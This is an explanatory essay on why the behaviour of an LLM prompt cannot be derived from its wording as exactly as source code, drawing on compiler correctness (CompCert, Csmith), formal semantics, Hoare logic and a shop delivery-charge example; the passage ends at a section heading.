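# Why the effects of an LLM prompt cannot be worked out as exactly as those of source code

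## Prompts, programs and three kinds of predictability

Source code is the text in which programmers write software. A prompt is the text that a person or a program gives to a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to get a response. Both use writing to direct a computer, and since about 2023 many programmers have described prompts as the newest kind of source code. Someone who knows a programming language can usually work out what code will do by reading it, but a prompt's writer can only form expectations, often good ones, and cannot derive the model's behaviour from the words.

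### Source code and compilers

A computer's processor carries out machine code, which consists of rows of ones and zeros that stand for tiny operations, such as loading a number or adding two. Few people write machine code by hand. *LLMs Are Stochastic Compilers*, a tutorial from April 2023, illustrates the usual alternatives with the task of adding 1 and 2. Assembly language replaces the ones and zeros with short commands, so that `ADD AX, BX` adds the contents of two storage slots in the processor. In C the programmer writes `int sum = a + b;` and in Python `sum = a + b`, and neither line refers to the processor. A compiler translates source code such as C into machine code. Python normally runs through an interpreter, a program that carries out the source code as it goes.

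Programmers did not always trust compilers. Loukides (2024), in *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?*, recalls that early compilers had bugs and that each vendor's compiler had its own quirks, so programmers read the assembly code to find out why a program misbehaved. Compilers improved, and language standards reduced the differences between vendors. Today, a programmer surprised by a C program is much more likely to have misunderstood the language's specification than to have found a compiler bug. Loukides uses Kevlin Henney's phrase "repository of determinism" for the layer at which a programmer can find out for certain what the machine will do. For most programmers, that layer is now the source code. Source code can be that layer because a programming language has a semantics, which defines what every expression means independently of any one run.

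### How a language model turns a prompt into text

Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The language model is a very large mathematical function whose internal numbers, called weights, come from training on text. It uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the model produces a token that marks the end. Nearly all the probability may go to "Paris" after "The capital of France is", while several tokens will share it after "My favourite colour is".

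For a prompt x and a reply of n tokens, y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole reply is a product:

P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Each token becomes part of the input for all later ones, so one different choice early on can change the rest of the reply. The temperature setting controls how random each choice is. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token.

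In this loop, the words of the prompt shift the probabilities by an amount that depends on the training. The software never looks up what an instruction such as "be concise" requires.

Chat products add instructions that their users seldom see. *Prompts are Programs* (Guy, de Halleux and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the user prompt, which is what someone types into a chatbot, from the system prompt, a fixed set of instructions that the developer writes in advance. The software combines the two, often with documents, and sends the result to the model. The paper's example of a system prompt uses two sentences to describe the input, a sentence and a word from it, and ask for the word's part of speech. Given "The cat ate the hat." and "hat", the model should return the tag for a noun. The system prompts of commercial assistants can run to many pages and cover tone, permitted topics and what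 to do when a customer gets angry.

### Prompts that produce code and prompts that run

Prompts have two uses in software, and arguments about predictability often confuse them. One use is to have a model write code. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) gives the example "add error handling to this function". The model might catch exceptions, validate the inputs, return error codes or write to a log, and it might choose differently the next time. The developer reads and tests the result, perhaps asks again, and keeps a version. From then on, the code determines what the program does. The vague prompt made more work for the developer, but the finished program can be inspected in the same way as any other in the same language.

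In the other use, the prompt affects behaviour directly rather than through code. An airline's customer service assistant, for example, receives its system prompt with every conversation, and how it handles a late refund request depends on that prompt, the customer's message and the model. In *Prompts Are Programs Too!*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2025) reserve the term "prompt program" for this kind of prompt, which accepts variable inputs and which a model executes inside an application. Their definition excludes a one-off chat to debug an error message. One of their examples of a prompt program takes a meeting transcript and an attendee's name, and returns that person's tasks and deadlines.

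The author of a prompt program writes it before seeing the inputs, and often nobody checks an output before it takes effect. Agents are LLMs that take actions through software tools. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), an agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant to a person who reviews its work but unacceptable when it works alone.

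The distinction between the two uses shifts once developers stop reading the generated code. *Compilers Based on Large Language Models?* (2023) already described a set-up in which programmers would leave that code alone, as they do the assembly code a compiler produces. In his talk *The New Code*, Grove (2025), an alignment researcher at OpenAI, complained that developers keep the generated code and throw away the prompt, which he likened to shredding the source and carefully storing the compiled binary. He proposed a written specification that states the team's intentions and outlives any particular version of the code. In a June 2025 thread on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, the user TZubiri went further, saying that the prompts are the source code and that the generated code does not belong in the repository.

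If a team took this advice literally and regenerated its code for every release, the software's behaviour would again depend on the prompt and the current version of the model, rather than on a reviewed program. Loukides instead recommends that programmers stop regenerating code once they need to reproduce and fix bugs. In *Djinnlang* (2026), programmers also treat the generated code as disposable, but they write in a specification language instead of plain English, and other parts of the toolchain verify the LLM's output.

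### Repeatability, stability under rewording, predictability from the text

"Predictable" can mean at least three things. *Repeatability*, or determinism, means that the same input gives the same output every time. *Stability under rewording* means that inputs with the same meaning give equivalent outputs. *Predictability from the text* means that a reader can work out the behaviour from the text without running it. A system can have one of these properties and lack another.

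The Python expression `random.randint(1, 6)` simulates rolling a die. Its output is not repeatable, because it can change from run to run, but a reader who knows Python can tell in advance that the result will be a whole number from 1 to 6, each equally likely.

An assistant can be perfectly repeatable without being stable under rewording. Suppose a company's assistant always cancels the subscription when a customer writes "cancel my subscription", but always asks which plan the customer means when the message is "end my plan".

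An example of the last case is a model that always answers "Suggest a name for a grey cat" with "Misty", and gives the same answer to "What should I call my grey cat?" The output is repeatable and stays the same when the prompt is reworded. But nothing in either sentence leads to "Misty", so the prompt's author learns of it only by running the prompt. This hardly matters for a cat's name, but it matters more when the prompt doesn't specify whether a customer with a damaged parcel gets a refund, and the model gives the same answer ten thousand times.

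Rabanser and colleagues measured the first two properties separately. They tested 15 models on customer service cases and on general assistant work such as web research. They ran every task five times, with the temperature at 0 wherever the model allowed it. Runs can differ even at temperature 0, partly because a server's load affects the arithmetic. A task's consistency score is (2p − 1)², where p is the fraction of runs that succeed. The score is 1 when all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 when four succeed, and 0.04 when three do. To measure robustness to rewording, they had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of every task and divided the success rate on the paraphrases by the success rate on the originals, capping the result at 1.

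Robustness, which in the study also covers faulty tools and changed data formats, generally improved with model size, but small models were often as consistent as large ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that larger models have more routes to a solution and therefore vary more between runs. Their rewording score is lenient because it compares averages, so a model could fail on quite different tasks after the paraphrase and still score 1. Their "predictability" score measures whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success, not what a reader could have predicted from the prompt.

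### The LLM as compiler

The comparison of LLMs with compilers slightly predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Researchers were discussing it earlier that year in connection with coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot. In January 2023 Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, posted that English was the hottest new programming language. The blog post *LLMs are compilers* quoted him and argued that an LLM turns English into a language like C++, just as a compiler turns C++ into machine code, and that programmers will eventually have as little need to inspect the LLM's output as the compiler's. *LLMs Are Stochastic Compilers* compared the prompt to a program, the model to a compiler and the graphics chip to a processor, but called the analogy imprecise and warned that a prompt might need several tries.

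In *Software is Changing (Again)*, a June 2025 talk, Karpathy sorted software into three generations: code that people write, the weights of trained neural networks, and prompts. Wang (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0*, thought that this put too much weight on prompts alone and credited the best results to combinations of the three. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* reports that Karpathy later changed his comparison, describing the LLM as an interpreter and the program as whatever text is in its context. An interpreter is a better comparison for a system prompt than a compiler, because the LLM produces no translated program that anyone could read.

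Researchers use the slogan "prompts are programs" in a more modest sense. Guy and colleagues mean that prompts need the same kinds of testing, debugging and maintenance as other software. They acknowledge that the same prompt can give different results on different calls, and that a new model may need a new prompt. Liang and colleagues interviewed 20 developers and found that even those who had written dozens of prompts struggled to form reliable expectations of what a prompt would do.

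Critics object to the comparison for different reasons. Edsger Dijkstra argued against programming in natural language in the 1970s, long before it was practical. *Position: Natural Language Should Not Fully Replace Formal Languages* (2026) holds that natural language works best when it leaves things open. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey of work that combines LLMs and compilers, objects that a compiler must guarantee that the translated program keeps the original's meaning, while an LLM can introduce subtle bugs. Eline (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*, adds that a production compiler is the work of a whole software community as well as a piece of code.

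The most common objection, though, is about repeatability. In *LLMs bring a new nature of abstraction*, the software writer Martin Fowler argued that he could compile a Fortran function a hundred times and get exactly the same bugs, but couldn't count on that consistency from a stored prompt. *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, from the same blog as *LLMs are compilers*, replies that the analogy between LLMs and compilers was only about the step up in abstraction, and that engineers combine unreliable components all the time.

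In a June 2025 Hacker News thread on Fowler's article (item 44366904), the user furyofantares shifted the discussion away from repeatability. furyofantares wrote that one can certainly make a model deterministic, and could even store prompts and model details in place of code, though that would be a very poor choice. The user called this technical determinism and distinguished it from practical determinism, which is the prompt author's ability to predict the results. According to furyofantares, two prompts that mean the same thing to their author will give different results, and with practice the author gets better at guessing what a change will do but never reaches the precision of reasoning about code. Technical determinism is the same as repeatability, while practical determinism covers both stability under rewording and predictability from the text.

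Another user in the thread, dcminter, had got wildly unintended results from a misplaced semicolon in C, and so doubted that any programmer would expect similar prompts to give similar outputs. But the C standard defines what the misplaced semicolon does, so a programmer who spots it can work out the consequences without running the program.

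## How source code gets an exact meaning and how a compiler preserves it

Suppose an online shop charges 5 for delivery and waives the charge on orders over 50. In C, a programmer might write:

`delivery = 5; if (total > 50) delivery = 0;`

If the programmer accidentally types a semicolon after the closing bracket, as in `if (total > 50); delivery = 0;`, every customer gets free delivery. In C, a lone semicolon is a complete statement that does nothing, so the `if` controls only that empty statement and `delivery = 0` runs for every order.

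### One structure for each program

A compiler groups a program's characters into words and symbols, then uses the language's grammar to arrange them in a tree. In the correct version of the shop's rule, the `if` has two branches, one for the condition `total > 50` and one for the assignment `delivery = 0`.

A careless grammar can allow two parse trees for the same text. Gordon (2016), in *Background reading on Hoare Logic*, gives an example from a small teaching language: `IF S1 THEN C1 ELSE C2; C3`. C3 could belong to the ELSE branch, or it could follow the whole conditional and run in every case. Gordon adds brackets wherever this matters. C's fixed rule is that an `if` controls a single statement unless braces group several. So in `if (total > 50) delivery = 0; gift = 1;` every customer gets the gift, however the programmer lays out the line.

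### A meaning for each construct

Once a program has one structure, a semantics can assign a meaning to each part of it. Scott and Strachey (1971), in *Toward a Mathematical Semantics for Computer Languages*, developed the approach that computer scientists now call denotational semantics. It gives every expression a mathematical object as its meaning, independently of any machine. They introduced it with binary numerals. A numeral is 0, or 1, or a shorter numeral n followed by 0 or 1, and four equations give the number V⟦n⟧ that each numeral stands for:

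V⟦0⟧ = 0

V⟦1⟧ = 1

V⟦n0⟧ = 2 × V⟦n⟧

V⟦n1⟧ = 2 × V⟦n⟧ + 1

In 110, the first digit, 1, stands for one, so 11 stands for 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, and 110 stands for 2 × 3 = 6. Four equations are enough for infinitely many numerals because the language is compositional, which means that the meaning of a whole depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they are joined.

The meaning of a command is a function from states to states, where a state σ records the current value of every variable. ⟦A⟧(σ) is the state that results from running command A in state σ. Textbooks often write assignment as `:=` and keep = for equality. In that notation, and assuming that checking a condition changes nothing, the shop's program needs three equations:

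⟦x := e⟧(σ) = σ with x changed to the value of e in σ

⟦A; B⟧(σ) = ⟦B⟧(⟦A⟧(σ))

⟦if E then A⟧(σ) = ⟦A⟧(σ) if E is true in σ, and σ if E is false

Take an order with total t. By the first equation, `delivery := 5` makes delivery 5 and leaves total at t. By the second, the `if` starts from that state. By the third, it sets delivery to 0 if t is more than 50 and otherwise changes nothing. The final charge is therefore a function of the total:

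d(t) = 0 if t > 50, and 5 otherwise.

### Changing one character

Now suppose the programmer changes `>` to `>=`. The same derivation gives a new function, d′(t) = 0 if t ≥ 50, and 5 otherwise. The two functions differ only when t ≥ 50 is true and t > 50 is false, which happens only when t is 50. An order of 50 now gets free delivery, and every other order costs the same as before.

The change can therefore affect other code in the shop's software only if that code uses `delivery`, directly or through another value, and the order is exactly 50.

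Other edits leave the program's meaning unchanged. The programmer can replace `total > 50` with `50 < total`, because the equation for `if` depends only on whether the condition is true in σ. Two conditions that agree in every state therefore give the same function, and swapping them doesn't change the meaning of any larger program built from that function. Scott and Strachey called two commands equivalent when their meanings are the same function. If totals are whole numbers, `total > 49` can also replace `total >= 50`, but not if a total can be 49.99.

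Expressions that change the state need more care. If `next_price()` fetches the next price from a list, then `next_price() + next_price()` adds two successive prices, while `2 * next_price()` doubles one price.

### Hoare's rules

Two years before Scott and Strachey's paper, Hoare (1969) called programming "an exact science" in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, because we can in principle work out everything a program will do from its text by deduction alone. He gave rules for these deductions. In the notation Gordon uses, the basic statement is {P} C {Q}, which means that if condition P holds before command C runs, and C finishes, then condition Q holds afterwards.

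Hoare's axiom for assignment is

{P[e/x]} x := e {P}

where P[e/x] is the condition P with e written in place of x. For something to be true of x after the assignment, it must have been true of e before it. Hoare's rule of composition joins two steps: from {P} A {R} and {R} B {Q}, conclude {P} A; B {Q}. Gordon's notes also have a rule for conditionals. For an `if` without an `else`, it amounts to this: if {P and E} A {Q}, and if P without E already implies Q, then {P} if E then A {Q}.

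These rules are enough to prove the delivery rule correct. Let Q be the condition that either total > 50 and delivery = 0, or total ≤ 50 and delivery = 5.

1. Write 0 in place of delivery in Q. Since 0 = 0 is true and 0 = 5 is false, what remains is total > 50. The assignment axiom therefore gives {total > 50} delivery := 0 {Q}.
2. If delivery is 5 and total is at most 50, Q holds already. The rule for conditionals gives {delivery = 5} if total > 50 then delivery := 0 {Q}.
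3. After `delivery := 5`, delivery is 5 whatever the order. Composition then gives {true} delivery := 5; if total > 50 then delivery := 0 {Q}.

The word "true" in the last line means that the proof assumes nothing about the order.

Hoare's rule for loops works even when the number of repetitions depends on the input. It requires a condition that every pass leaves true. His example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. The remainder r starts at x and the quotient q at 0, and while y ≤ r, the program subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The condition is x = r + y × q. It holds at the start because x = x + y × 0, and each pass preserves it because r decreases by y while y × q increases by y. When the loop stops, r is less than y, so q and r are the correct quotient and remainder for any non-negative whole numbers x and y.

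If y is 0, however, r never shrinks and the loop never stops. Hoare's rules describe the result only if the program finishes, which Gordon calls partial correctness. Total correctness also requires a proof that the program finishes.

### What a compiler has to preserve

These proofs are about source code, but the processor runs machine code. Leroy (2009), in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, defined precisely what a compiler must do for the conclusions to carry over. A program's observable behaviour B is its record of input and output, together with whether it finishes, runs forever or "goes wrong", for example by reading past the end of an array. S ⇓ B means that program S can run with behaviour B. If S is the source program and C the compiled one, the requirement is:

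S safe ⇒ for every B, (C ⇓ B ⇒ S ⇓ B)

A safe program is one that cannot go wrong. The compiled version of a safe program may do only what the source allows.

Leroy found it too strict to require the two programs to have exactly the same behaviours. A language may permit several orders for evaluating the parts of an expression, and the compiler has to pick one. The compiler may also remove a division by zero whose result the program never uses, so that the compiled program keeps running where the source would have gone wrong. The weaker requirement is still enough for the programmer, because if every behaviour of a safe source program meets some specification, such as condition Q for the delivery charge, every behaviour of the compiled program meets it too.

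Leroy and his collaborators built CompCert, a compiler from a large subset of C to PowerPC assembly language, and proved that it meets this standard. They wrote the proof in Coq, a system in which people construct proofs and a small program checks every step. The compiler worked in 14 passes through 8 intermediate languages, each with its own formal semantics, and they combined the proofs for each pass into one for the whole chain. CompCert's *Context and motivations* states the resulting theorem: whenever the compiler produces code without reporting an error, the code's observable behaviour is one of the source program's possible behaviours.

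The work took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq. About 14% of those lines described the compiler's algorithms, 10% the semantics of the languages, and 76% the proof. On a small set of test programs, the compiled code ran on average 7% slower than code produced by GCC, a widely used compiler, at its first level of optimisation.

### A compiler that picks registers at random

Processors do their arithmetic in a small number of storage slots called registers, so a compiler has to decide which values go where. Two values that the program still needs at the same moment, such as `total` and `delivery`, must not share a register. Finding a good allocation is hard, and the procedure CompCert used was difficult to prove correct. Leroy therefore left it unproved and instead proved the correctness of a simple checker that examined each allocation. The checker tested whether conflicting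 values had different places and whether each value had the right kind of register. If the check failed, compilation stopped, so CompCert's correctness did not depend on how the allocation was found.

The blog post *Nondeterminism's not the problem* imagines a compiler that picks a register at random whenever it has a choice. Compiling the same source twice would almost certainly give different machine code, but the compiler would still be correct because both versions would do what the source requires.

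Seemann (2026) argues in *Is AI the next layer of abstraction?* that translation from one level of abstraction to the next must be deterministic as well as well defined. The random compiler's translation is well defined but not deterministic, yet a programmer could still work out the program's behaviour from the source.

Determinism does help when something breaks. Hans (2026), in *Understanding how software works*, values it because it lets him trace a fault through the layers beneath his code. If the random compiler had a bug that affected only certain registers, the fault might appear in one build but not in the next.

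### Testing compilers with random programs

Most compilers have no proof of correctness. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) examines how often they go wrong. The team wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs, and spent three years using it to look for compiler bugs. Each test program did a long series of calculations and printed a number that summarised the results. The researchers compiled the program with several compilers, ran each compiled version and compared the numbers. If one compiler's number differed from the majority's, that compiler was probably at fault.

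The comparison works only if every test program has a single correct result. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, for which it sets no requirements, and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, for which the compiler may choose among options. Csmith therefore had to generate programs that avoided undefined behaviour and whose results did not depend on the compiler's choices. Much of its complexity came from the analysis this required.

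Yang and colleagues reported 325 bugs to 11 compiler teams. Of these, 79 were in GCC and 202 were in LLVM, another widely used free compiler. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority, which blocks a release. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid program and silently produced wrong code for another. One version of GCC, which shipped with the Ubuntu operating system, miscompiled a function comparing 1 with 255, so the function returned that 1 was greater.

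Csmith is designed to combine features of C in unusual ways, so these figures do not show how likely an ordinary program is to hit a compiler bug. Compilers have also improved since the study, partly because their developers fixed most of the reported bugs. In July 2019 John Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, ran a million tests on LLVM overnight without finding a crash or a wrong result.

CompCert did much better than the other compilers in the study. The researchers found six cases in which it silently produced wrong code, all in the front end, which had no proof at that time. In two other cases, CompCert generated an instruction with a number too large for its field, because its formal description of PowerPC assembly lacked the size limit. The assembler, which turns assembly language into machine code, caught those errors. After the developers extended the proof to more of the front end,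 about six years of processor time spent on testing found no wrong-code bugs in the early 2011 development version. Csmith found no bugs in the optimising passes, where the other compilers had many of theirs.

Leroy had identified both weak points in advance. He listed the parts users still had to take on trust: the unproved front end, assembler and linker, the tools that built CompCert, Coq itself, and the formal semantics of the source and target languages. He thought the semantics were perhaps the most delicate, because no proof can show that a formal definition matches what the C standard's writers and ordinary programmers mean. Sandrine Blazy, who worked on CompCert, told ETAPS, a group of European software conferences, that defining a realistic semantics for C was a first challenge.

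### Where exact reasoning stops or becomes impractical

Undefined behaviour is a gap in the definition of C itself. A common case is signed integer overflow, which occurs when a calculation goes past the largest or smallest number that fits in a variable. Yang and colleagues observed that several compilers treated `(x+1) > x` as always true, yet calculated the largest integer plus one as the smallest integer. The C standard allows both results because it places no requirement on a program that overflows. If the delivery rule is written in C, `total - 50 > 0` cannot safely replace `total > 50` for every integer, because the subtraction overflows if the total is negative enough.

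Yang and colleagues describe a serious case from Google's Native Client, which ran untrusted programs in a protected area. A routine rewrite left the code shifting the number 1 by 32 places in a 32-bit integer, which is undefined. The compiler used this to turn a safety check into an instruction that did nothing.

Hoare recommended leaving some choices open, including the range of integers and the treatment of overflow, so that a language could run efficiently on different hardware. But he wanted the language's definition to list the options, which for overflow included stopping, returning the largest number or wrapping round to zero. A programmer could then state which option a proof relied on. CompCert's semantics for C fixed the result of signed overflow and the order of evaluation, and treated most other undefined cases as going wrong.

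Floating-point arithmetic, which computers use for most numbers with fractions, has exact rules, but its results can surprise people. In the usual 64-bit format, `0.1 + 0.2 > 0.3` is true, because 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 have no exact binary form and the rounding errors don't cancel. A shop that adds prices this way and offers free delivery above a threshold could give it on a basket that comes to exactly the threshold. The order of additions can also change the result. A programmer can derive these results from the rounding rules, but not from school algebra.

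In concurrent programs, two or more sequences of instructions, called threads, run at the same time. Suppose a shop has one lamp left and two threads handle two orders. Each checks the stock, finds one lamp and sells it before either reduces the count. This is a race condition, a fault that depends on timing. A semantics can define which outcomes are possible, but the reader has to consider every possible order of the steps. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. Susan Owicki extended Hoare's rules to such programs by having the programmer prove each thread separately, then show that no step in one thread invalidates the proof of another. Hans estimates that timing problems make code at least ten times as complex, though he usually finds them understandable in the end.

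A large program can be too hard to understand in full even if every line has an exact meaning. Hoare expected proofs about programs to be difficult even for very capable programmers, and perhaps feasible only for simple designs. To predict what a change will do, programmers instead read the part they mean to change and rely on descriptions of the functions it calls. According to Hoare, this is sound if a programmer can always replace one subroutine with another that satisfies the same criterion. If a description is wrong, or the caller depends on something it doesn't mention, the prediction fails.

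In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no general procedure can decide a question about what programs do if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. For example, if we add `delivery := 0` to the end of a program p that never mentions `delivery`, the new program sets `delivery` to 0 exactly when p finishes. A procedure that could determine, for every program, whether it ever sets `delivery` to 0 could therefore also determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing had already proved impossible.

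A proof can still answer such a question about a particular program, as the proof of the delivery rule did, but Rice's theorem means that an automatic checker must sometimes fail to reach an answer. Leroy notes that a tool for checking whether compiled code matches its source cannot recognise every correct translation, so it should reject any it cannot confirm.

Even a very short program can be hard to analyse. Gordon gives the example of a loop that halves a number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, until it reaches 1. Each step is easy to work out, but whether the loop stops for every starting number depends on the Collatz conjecture, which was unsolved when he wrote in 2016.

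### What counts as a bug

Source code is predictable from its text in the sense that a reader can use fixed rules to work out what a piece of code does in a given state, and often how far the effects of a change can reach. This does not require foreseeing everything the program will do. Seemann quotes Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in 1972 that the purpose of abstraction is to create "a new semantic level in which one can be absolutely precise".

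The same rules determine who is at fault when a program misbehaves. *Nondeterminism's not the problem* notes that the Java language specification runs to 892 pages. If a program does not behave as the specification requires, the Java tools have a bug that someone can fix. Otherwise, the programmer has to look for the mistake in the program or in their own understanding of it.

Yang and colleagues' random programs show that this standard works even when no one knows in advance what number a program will print. Each program had only one correct result, so when two compilers disagreed, at least one of them had a bug.

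## Why a prompt has no fixed meaning to reason from

Suppose the shop replaces its C code with a customer service assistant that handles delivery charges. The system prompt contains the sentences "Delivery costs 5. Delivery is free on orders over 50." A customer with a basket of 40 asks about the charge, and the assistant replies that delivery is free. If a compiled program had given this answer, the programmer could have derived the right charge from the source and, if the source was correct, looked for a fault in the compiler. The assistant's answer is clearly wrong too, but nobody can name a rule of the prompt's language that the model broke.

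*Nondeterminism's not the problem* attributes this to prompts lacking the semantics that programming languages have. No specification like Java's defines what a model must do with the sentence "Delivery is free on orders over 50". So when the output is not what the user wanted, there is no bug in the tools to fix.

### English has a meaning, but nothing ties the model to it

The slogan is too strong if taken literally, because the two sentences do have a meaning that readers share. Every reader of English knows that 40 is not over 50, so the customer, the shop and any bystander can agree that the assistant got it wrong. The argument needs only the narrower claim that nothing guarantees the model's response will follow from what the sentences mean to a reader. A C programmer has a definition of what the code means and a compiler whose job is to preserve that meaning. The prompt's author has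 a rougher definition and no equivalent of the compiler.

Someone who asks a current model for a Python function that sorts a list can be nearly certain of getting one. The post's claim that a developer knows "literally none" of the properties of generated code before inspecting or testing it is therefore wrong about what people can expect. But that near certainty comes from experience with models, and studying the request alone could not produce it.

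OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution come closer to a specification. They describe in English how the companies' models should treat instructions, and a made-up delivery charge would count as a failure under either. But neither document fixes the output for a given sentence, and the companies can only train their models towards it. Developers also can't repair a model as they would a compiler, by finding the lines that mistranslate a construct and correcting them. No lines in a model are responsible for "over 50", so its developers have to train it further, which changes weights that other prompts depend on too.

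Researchers who design languages for writing prompts face the same problem. Wu, Yang and Murali (2026) point out in *Imprompt* that a conventional programming language rests on a fixed set of low-level instructions, which a language model lacks. They therefore see no direct way to give a prompt language a formal semantics. In their language, a program's meaning depends on how a compiler turns it into requests to the model, so two compilers can give the same program different meanings. They also can't assume that a model will carry out the commands in a prompt in the order they appear.

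Ordinary prompts have even less structure. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026), in *Prompts in the Wild*, collected 57,640 prompts from software projects on GitHub and had an LLM label their parts. One expert then checked the labels for 100 prompts. They were right about the prompt's language 93% of the time, but about the type of output it asked for only 60.4% of the time. Many of the errors occurred where the prompt only implied the answer, for example through a few sample outputs, whereas a function's declaration in C includes the type of its result.

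### Where an instruction's effect comes from

The assistant usually gives the right charge because of how it was trained. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights to make it better at predicting the next token in an enormous quantity of human writing. They then train it on examples of instructions with good responses, and on ratings of its own answers, so that it tends to follow instructions rather than merely continue the text. No one writes down what "over" means at either stage. The model learns a pattern of use that normally agrees with the dictionary.

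The way the model applies its weights makes it hard to isolate the effect of one phrase. Mainstream LLMs are Transformers, a type of neural network that represents each token as a list of numbers, or vector. The vector starts out encoding the token and its position, and dozens of layers then update it in turn. Leaving out some detail, the definition in Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), *Ask, and it shall be given*, gives this update for the vector zᵢ of the i-th token:

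zᵢ′ = zᵢ + φ(aᵢ₁v(z₁) + aᵢ₂v(z₂) + … + aᵢᵢv(zᵢ))

The weights determine the functions φ and v. Each number aᵢⱼ sets how much token i draws on token j. The model gets these numbers by comparing zᵢ with the vector of every token up to that point, then scaling the results to add up to 1, so a larger share for one token leaves less for the others. When the model writes the charge into its reply, it draws on the delivery rule, the customer's message, any instructions about tone and the words it has already produced, so how much "over 50" contributes depends on everything else in the context.

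For a prompt s, the weights and the temperature fix the probability of every possible reply, and Wu and colleagues write this distribution as D[s]. Defining the meaning of s as D[s] would be as exact as anything in Scott and Strachey, but it would lack the property that made their equations useful, which is that two commands with the same meaning are interchangeable inside any larger program. Suppose that "Suggest a name for a grey cat" and "What should I call my grey cat?" have the same distribution because the reply to both is certain to be "Misty". If the author adds "Then suggest a second one" to each, the two longer prompts may still have different distributions, so D for a whole prompt cannot be worked out from D for its parts.

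D[s] is also specific to one model, and working it out means doing the arithmetic with billions of weights, which is the same as running the model. In some cases there are shortcuts, such as a developer's experience with similar prompts. But no word-level rules let us work out what a prompt does, as three equations let us do for the delivery program.

### What the Turing-completeness proofs establish

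A system is Turing-complete if, given enough time and memory, it can carry out any computation that any computer can. Qiu and colleagues proved that prompting is Turing-complete. They showed that a single Transformer of fixed size can compute every function φ that a computer can, because for each φ some prompt makes it produce φ(x) for every input x. Prompts therefore seem to match source code in the range of functions they can specify.

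The researchers constructed this Transformer by choosing its weights themselves rather than training it. Its vocabulary has 23 tokens, 13 of which are operations of an imaginary machine with two tapes, A and B, whose cells hold 0 or 1. `AL` moves one cell to the left on tape A, `B1` writes a 1 on tape B, and `A?` followed by a distance jumps to another instruction if the current cell on tape A holds a 1. The prompt is a program made of these operations. The Transformer runs it by writing out each operation as it goes, and it reconstructs the state of the tapes from this record. The proof assumes exact arithmetic and allows the record to grow as long as the computation requires.

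The theorem shows that a fixed model need not limit what prompts can express, but it does not cover trained models or prompts in English. The prompts in the proof are easier to reason about than English prompts, because Qiu and colleagues first defined what each token does and then built a network that implements those definitions. The theorem depends on these defined meanings, and a patient reader could use them to work through a prompt with pencil and paper.

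Turing-completeness means that Rice's theorem applies, so no procedure can answer every question about what such prompts do. But the same is true of C programs, so Rice's theorem cannot explain why prompts are harder to predict than code.

Other researchers have tested trained models. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, found a system prompt that made Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly apply all 2,027 rules of a simple system that can imitate any computer. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, did the same with Llama 4, whose weights are public, and a system of 1,857 rules. This smaller system reads the first two symbols of a string, looks up the rule for that pair, adds one or two symbols to the end and moves forward by one symbol. They found the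 prompt with an automated search that started with an English description of the task and revised it based on the rules the model still got wrong.

They ran the model at temperature 0 on all 1,857 rules to establish that the final prompt works, rather than deriving this from the prompt's wording. The check was complete only because the list of cases was finite and short, whereas a shop's customers can type anything.

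Lewandowski and colleagues then showed that networks with random weights, which had not been trained on any text, could run the same system. They trained separate, smaller networks to translate the symbols into inputs that produced the right responses. They conclude that training gives a model no extra computational power but makes it more programmable, meaning that a person can more easily find a prompt that gets the desired behaviour. They also infer that a failure to get some behaviour from a model is in principle a failure to find the right prompt. Even if that is true, a proof that the prompt exists doesn't help anyone recognise it by reading it.

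### What the delivery rule leaves open

Even a model that followed English perfectly would not settle every delivery charge, because the two sentences in the shop's prompt don't cover every order:

- A basket comes to 45 before a 20% tax and 54 after it.
- A customer with a basket of 52 enters a code for 10% off and pays 46.80.
- A customer spends 60, gets free delivery, then returns an item that cost 20. The shop might want its 5 back.
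- An order comes to exactly 50. Strictly, "over 50" excludes it, but people often use the phrase loosely, and the customer may well argue the point.

The C program answers all four questions. A customer pays 5 on an order of exactly 50. The programmer can find out whether `total` includes tax and discounts by reading the line that calculates it. If no line charges for delivery after a return, nobody pays. The answers may be bad, and the programmer may never have thought about tax, but the code contains the answers before the first customer arrives.

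A program usually does nothing about a case its programmer left out, but a model still has to reply when its prompt leaves something out. If the prompt doesn't include a return policy and a customer asks about a return, the model will come up with a policy, and it may come up with a different one for the next customer.

People often leave gaps in their instructions to each other. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites work in linguistics that treats this kind of incompleteness as a common feature of human language. A new employee at the shop would ask the manager to fill in what was missing. The assistant can ask only the customer, who has a stake in the answer because they want free delivery.

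The author could add sentences about tax, discounts and returns. These would help with the cases the author has thought of, but models follow each instruction less reliably as the list grows.

### How models fill the gaps

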